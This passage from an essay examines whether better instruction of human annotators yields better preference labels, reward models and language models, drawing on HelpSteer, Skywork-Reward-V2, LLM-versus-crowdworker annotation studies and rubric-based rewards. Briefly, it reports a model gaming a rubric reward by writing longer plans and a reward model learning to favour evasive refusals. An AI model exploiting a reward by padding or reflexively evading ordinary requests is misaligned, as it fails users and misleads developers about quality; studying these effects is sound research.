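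Benton concludes that if junior examiners consistently reject a definitive mark, the board could replace it with their average, even without the senior examiner's agreement. Similarly, if annotators consistently reject the label on a gold question about a fact, a developer could replace it with theirs after checking the fact. If the question concerns house style, the developer may keep its label, but it should find out why trained annotators keep choosing the other one.

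### Lessons that leave the verdict open

A developer can teach annotators the task, the scale, how to check facts and how to report doubt without telling them which answer should win. Lessons on the task cover whose preference to report, how far to read and what each button records. To teach the scale, the developer can use pairs whose winner nobody disputes. An answer with one spelling mistake beside the same answer without it illustrates "slightly better", and a relevant answer beside one on an unrelated subject illustrates "much better". Annotators learn from these pairs how far apart the levels are, without being told whether to prefer longer or shorter answers.

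To teach fact-checking, the trainer can take the claim that sterling silver never tarnishes and show annotators how to find two sources that didn't copy each other. The practice claims should differ from those in the real work. Doroudi and colleagues likewise gave web searchers expert solutions only to questions that weren't on the test.

Background information about an item can also help annotators. Amershi, Cakmak and colleagues describe two studies in which people labelled most accurately when they saw both the context and the system's prediction. In a preference project, however, showing annotators the prediction would give them the judgment they are supposed to make, and their labels would partly repeat it.

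Annotators should have separate options for different kinds of doubt, because the developer needs to handle each one differently. The developer should record "the answers are equally good" as a tie, send "I can't check this claim" to a specialist, and send "the guidelines don't cover this" to whoever maintains the guidelines. Annotators could also mark a range on the scale, such as anything from "no preference" to "better". Ofqual has considered something similar for exam results, which would replace a grade with a score such as 173, plus or minus 4.

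To check whether a lesson sways annotators toward one answer, the developer could give it to 100 randomly chosen annotators, withhold it from another 100, and show both groups a necklace pair with no factual errors. If 60% of the untaught group and 58% of the taught group choose the long answer, the lesson probably hasn't changed annotators' preferences. If only 35% of the taught group choose it, the lesson has. The margin of error for the difference between the groups is about 14 points, so the test would detect a large shift but could miss a small one.

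## Whether better instruction produces better reward models

Guidelines, practice and feedback can all make annotators agree more, but they are worth the money only if the reward model scores answers better as a result and the language model then improves.

Better instruction may not be worth its cost, partly because a developer can make up for random slips by buying more labels. Suppose annotators flip a share ε of their labels at random. The number of labels needed to rank two nearly equal answers with a given confidence is proportional to 1/(1 − 2ε)². If a training course cuts the flips from 20% to 10%, that number falls by a factor of (0.8/0.6)², so 1,000 labels from trained annotators are worth about 1,800 from untrained ones. The course saves money if it adds less than about 80% to the cost of a label.

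Collecting more labels can't remove an error that annotators share, so instruction is most valuable where it corrects such an error. Kappa measures agreement between annotators, so it can't be used to tell whether instruction has corrected a shared error.

### HelpSteer2 and the older datasets

Wang and colleagues cite the most striking figures in favour of careful annotation. The figures are for Chat-Hard, a part of RewardBench in which a reward model has to tell a great answer from a good one and guessing would score 50%. Llama-3-70B reward models trained on three older datasets (Anthropic's HH-RLHF, Open Assistant and HelpSteer) scored no more than 60%, while one trained on HelpSteer2 scored over 80%.

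*HelpSteer2* (2024) gave its annotators detailed instructions. They scored every answer from 0 to 4 for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, using guidelines that defined the levels. An answer earned 4 for correctness if it included everything necessary and nothing false, 3 if it left out a little but didn't mislead, and 2 if it mixed correct and incorrect information. Three to five people scored each answer, and NVIDIA removed the outliers and averaged the rest.

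But HelpSteer, one of the datasets that did badly, had detailed instructions too. According to *HelpSteer* (2023), its contractors received criteria for every level of every quality, along with annotated examples. They also took an introductory course that ended with a test on 35 responses. A clearer difference is that only one person scored each HelpSteer answer, so mistakes couldn't be averaged out. The four datasets also differ in their prompts and the models that wrote the answers, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of instruction.

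HelpSteer2's lead also shrinks on a wider set of tests. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, trained a separate reward model on each of about 40 public datasets and tested each model on seven benchmarks. One of the datasets was UltraFeedback, which GPT-4 labelled.

| Training data | Labels from | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | GPT-4 | 68.8 |
| HelpSteer3 | People | 68.2 |
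| HelpSteer2 | People | 63.6 |
| HelpSteer | People | 61.7 |
| HH-RLHF, harmlessness part | People | 44.8 |

HelpSteer2 beats HelpSteer by less than two points here, and UltraFeedback, which GPT-4 labeled, beats both. UltraFeedback has 64,000 prompts to HelpSteer2's 10,000, so quantity may explain much of its advantage.

In the last row, the reward model trained on the harmlessness data did worse than chance on one of the seven benchmarks, matching users' choices between chatbots' answers only 41.9% of the time. Anthropic's request for the more harmful response tended to reward evasion, and a reward model that had learned to favour evasion would do badly on ordinary requests. Other explanations are possible, but if this one is right, the question a developer asks annotators can harm a reward model more than careless answers to it.

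Wang and colleagues also compared scores and preferences collected for the same prompts and answers, although their aim was to compare training methods, not instructions. The same annotators scored each answer and then chose between the two. After filtering, agreement (kappa) was 0.791 for the helpfulness scores and 0.878 for the preferences. The best reward model trained from scratch on the preferences scored 92.7 on RewardBench, and the one trained on the helpfulness scores scored 93.0. Higher agreement did not produce a better model here, though a different training method might have made better use of the preferences.

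The annotators' written justifications didn't help the reward model either. A model trained to write a justification before its verdict scored 88.1, while one trained to give only the verdict scored 90.0. Asking for reasons may still make annotators more careful, but this experiment didn't test that.

### What human checking added in Skywork-Reward-V2

Liu and colleagues started from 40 million public preference pairs, most of them written by language models, and tried to pick out or correct the useful ones. Fewer than 20 trained annotators, including some of the researchers, checked a small part over about nine months. Language models labelled much more, using as examples up to eight similar pairs that people had checked.

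For each pair, a language model first described the type of task, how objective and controversial it was, and what a good answer would need. It also wrote a guideline for judging that pair. Human reviewers rated a sample of 500 guidelines 4.03 out of 5 on average. The protocol required annotators to check facts with a search engine and have a language model run any code, but to make the final decision themselves. They discarded pairs they couldn't decide. Each label took ten seconds to five minutes and cost $0.10 to $0.70.

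Human checking improved the reward model substantially. In the first round, new pairs filtered only by language models raised its average score by 0.1 points, while pairs filtered by people raised it by 2.3 points. After eight rounds, the full method scored 83.0, compared with about 74.5 for a version without human guidance.

Those figures don't separate the effect of instruction from the rest of what people contributed. A smaller experiment comes closer to measuring that effect. The same annotators labelled three sets of pairs, with a different amount of help for each, and the team trained a reward model on each set.

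| What annotators had | Average score | Gain over starting model |
|---|---|---|
| The conversation and two answers | 71.4 | +0.4 |
| The same, plus the description and guideline for each pair | 72.1 | +1.1 |
| The full protocol, including search engines and language models | 74.2 | +3.2 |

The descriptions and guidelines added 0.7 points. However, the three sets contained different pairs, and reward models trained on them before the experiment had already differed by up to 0.6 points, so the guidelines may have added almost nothing. The full protocol added a further 2.1 points, which is harder to explain by differences between the sets. But that step gave annotators both more instructions and better tools, and the tools may have mattered more. For example, an annotator who can look up the number of presidential electors can reject an answer of 270 without a better guideline.

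Liu and colleagues also noticed, but didn't study closely, that reward models tended to learn irrelevant patterns, such as the format of the text, when they mixed pairs with opposite preferences. If this early finding holds up, it favours teaching annotators one standard, at least when a developer trains a single reward model. But the team accepts that annotators who follow a guideline for each pair may not record minority preferences.

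A good reward model doesn't guarantee a good language model, either. Liu and colleagues trained a small Llama model against several reward models. Before this training, it averaged 33.2 on four tests. One of the team's earlier reward models had scored 93.1 on RewardBench, but training against it lowered the average to 31.6. Training against the best new reward model raised it to 40.9.

### The missing experiment

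No published experiment seems to have given the same pairs of answers to randomly assigned annotators, changed only their instructions, and then trained a reward model on each set of labels. The grid-game study trained reward functions on labels from taught and untaught people, with mixed results, but its subjects judged routes for a delivery van rather than written answers.

Anyone who runs the missing experiment will have to choose the test pairs carefully, because the labels in public benchmarks follow other people's standards. If a developer successfully teaches annotators to prefer the short necklace answer, and the benchmark's labels favour detail, better instruction will lower the reward model's score. The test pairs should therefore be labelled by the people who set the standard or, if the developer wants to know what users like, by users who have seen no guidelines. The developer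 should also train several reward models on each set of labels, since scores can differ by half a point even when the instructions are the same.

### Giving the standard to a model

A developer whose written standard is clear enough to teach new annotators may not need human annotators. It could put the guidelines and worked examples into a language model's prompt and have the model label the pairs, without training or paying annotators.

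Automatic labels already work for some judgements. *Instructions are all you need* (2025) describes a reward model that checks whether answers obey constraints in the prompt, and reports that manual labels didn't make it significantly more accurate than automatic ones. Liu and colleagues found language models more reliable than their annotators on maths and code. The combined verdicts of all the language models they had used for labelling averaged 86.0 on the seven benchmarks, within three points of their best reward model.

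Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, tested the argument on a wider range of material. They took one yes-or-no question from each of 14 political science studies, such as whether a text concerns taxes, and wrote a codebook (a set of labelling rules) for each question. The three researchers labelled the texts without discussing them. Thirteen language models and 165 crowdworkers also labelled texts, with each crowdworker labelling 20 for one study.

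They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which resembles kappa but works for any number of annotators:

alpha = 1 − observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance

Alpha uses the same scale as kappa, and lopsided labels lower it in the same way. In one study where nearly all the labels were "no", the researchers agreed on 88.7% of texts, but alpha was only 0.39.

On the crowdworkers' texts, the language models' average alpha with the researchers was 0.329, and the crowdworkers' was 0.199. This means the models disagreed with the researchers about a third less than chance would predict, and the crowdworkers disagreed with the researchers about a fifth less. The models did better in 11 of the 14 studies. Both figures are low partly because half of the texts were those on which the models had disagreed with each other most.

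The result is good evidence that a model can replace a crowdworker who has only read the rules. It is weaker evidence about trained annotators, because the crowdworkers had no practice or feedback. The researchers and GPT-5.5, one of the models tested, also had an advantage because the researchers had written the codebooks with its help.

Nakamura and colleagues then rewrote one codebook with clearer definitions and rules for mixed cases. Alpha among the three researchers rose from 0.27 to 0.64, which is unsurprising because they had written the new rules. The crowdworkers are a better test because the team randomly assigned them to the old or new version. Alpha among them rose from 0.05 to 0.36, but their agreement with the researchers rose only from 60% to 66%, which could be chance because the groups had 10 and 12 people. As in the research on rater training, clearer rules increased agreement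 among the people using them, but it is uncertain whether they brought those people closer to the rules' writers. Under the new codebook, agreement with the researchers also rose for most of the recent models but fell for two small, older ones.

### Instructions that suit people and instructions that suit models

The best instructions for people may not be the best for models. In *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement*, Huynh, Shelby and colleagues (2026) took school essays and answers to instructions that people had already scored, and had GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 score them using either the original rubric (the scoring criteria) or an edited one. They measured agreement between the human and model scores with Kendall's tau, which compares how two raters order pairs of texts. Leaving ties aside, a tau of 0.5 means that the two raters order 75%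 of pairs the same way.

The edits added background and three sample essays, and put each criterion in a separate request. On word choice in one set of essays, the tau between GPT-4o's scores and the human scores rose from 0.44 to 0.55. Separate requests mattered most when the models judged whether answers had followed instructions. When GPT-4o was given all the yes-or-no questions about an answer at once, it answered "yes" too readily, so its tau was 0.17. When it was given them one at a time, its tau was 0.46.

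Other edits had mixed effects. Adding background and examples to the separate requests lowered Llama's agreement with people on word choice. Cutting the sample essays in the overall rubric from about a dozen to three lowered GPT-4o's agreement with people on one essay question and raised it on another. People scored the essays using only the original rubrics, so the study can't show whether the edits would have helped them. Both models are about two years old, and newer ones may react differently. Still, guidelines that worked in a training course may not work unchanged in a prompt.

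Models are also more sensitive to wording than people are. Subasic and colleagues at the freelance marketplace Upwork gave five models reworded versions of the same scoring instructions. Repeated runs with identical instructions agreed closely (kappa of 0.89). Across the rewordings, the average kappa fell to 0.40, while the comparable figure for their ten human annotators was 0.80. Models were most consistent when checking whether an answer followed from given evidence (0.69), and least consistent when judging the overall quality of a reply in a conversation (0.26) or of an open-ended answer (0.28).

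Some of the rewordings weren't quite equivalent. One version asked whether a response was "understandable" and another whether it was "clear and easy to comprehend", which is a stricter standard, so a model's different answers may have reflected a real difference in meaning. Still, people given the same rewordings were much more consistent. Subasic and colleagues recommend using several wordings and combining the scores, which recovered most of the lost stability in their tests at about twice the cost of a single wording.

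### Why model judges still depend on instructed people

All of these studies judge models by how well they agree with people, which is informative only if those people understood the task. When Nakamura and colleagues labelled whether parliamentary speeches were emotive, their agreement (alpha) was −0.02, slightly worse than chance. A model that matched one of them perfectly on that question would not have shown that it could recognise emotive speech. A developer that replaces most of its annotators therefore still needs a few whose labels it trusts, and has to instruct them at least as well as before.

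The remaining annotators will also get the hardest work. Nakamura and colleagues recommend using disagreement among models to decide which texts people should review, and they tested this with five subject specialists on 40 texts. The specialists agreed with one another 93% of the time where the models agreed and 60% of the time where the models were split. Suppose models agree on 80% of a project's items. The annotators' overall agreement rate would then be 0.80 × 93% + 0.20 × 60%, or about 86%. If models take over the items they agree on, the rate drops to 60%, and a manager who kept the old pass mark of 75% would dismiss the whole team even though no one's work had got worse.

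New cases also need people, because a model can consistently apply a rule about length to situations its writers didn't consider. Suppose the assistant gains the ability to order the necklace. One answer recommends silver in a sentence, and another adds an offer to place the order. Under the old guidelines, the offer may count as padding, so someone has to notice the problem and decide what the rule should be.

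On contested questions, the argument for replacing annotators with a model works only where the annotators' job is to apply the developer's judgement, which a model can do by following the developer's guidelines. A model's labels aren't independent evidence of what users prefer, and they lack the authority of a representative panel's labels because nobody chose the model to represent them.

### Writing criteria instead of choosing between answers

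Some projects replace comparisons between answers with a list of criteria for each prompt, and a model checks answers against the list. Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025) used this method in *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* to train a model to plan research. A second language model read published papers and wrote a research goal and 15 criteria for each, and a third cut each list to ten. During training, the reward depended on the share of criteria that a plan met.

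Human experts checked the work at the end. They approved 84% of the criteria and preferred the trained model's plans to the original model's for 70% of the goals. At that rate of approval, an expert would reject one or two criteria in a list of ten. In the Skywork project, too, annotators corrected the descriptions and guidelines that a model had written for the pairs they checked.

An expert who writes or corrects criteria needs different instructions from one who compares answers. Goel and colleagues told their model to include only features that a good answer must have, and to leave out trivial details and results that nobody could predict. The same instructions would also suit a person. For the necklace question, an expert following them would include "gives the buyer a way to decide", but would include "mentions nickel" only if the buyer had said something about allergies.

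Experts also need a warning about length. In early experiments, Goel and colleagues found that training made plans much longer, partly because a longer plan is likely to meet more of the criteria, and they had to impose a limit. A jeweller who conscientiously listed ten things to consider would train the model to write long answers like the 356-word one.

The criteria also need weights. In the instruction-following data that Huynh and colleagues used, the same experts gave each answer an overall score and answered a list of yes-or-no questions about it. Tau between the overall scores and the share of "yes" answers was only a little over 0.5, perhaps because the share gave every question equal weight. Before using a list, an expert should score a dozen answers with it and separately choose between pairs of them. If the long necklace answer scores higher on the list but the expert prefers the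 short one, a criterion is missing or the weights are wrong.
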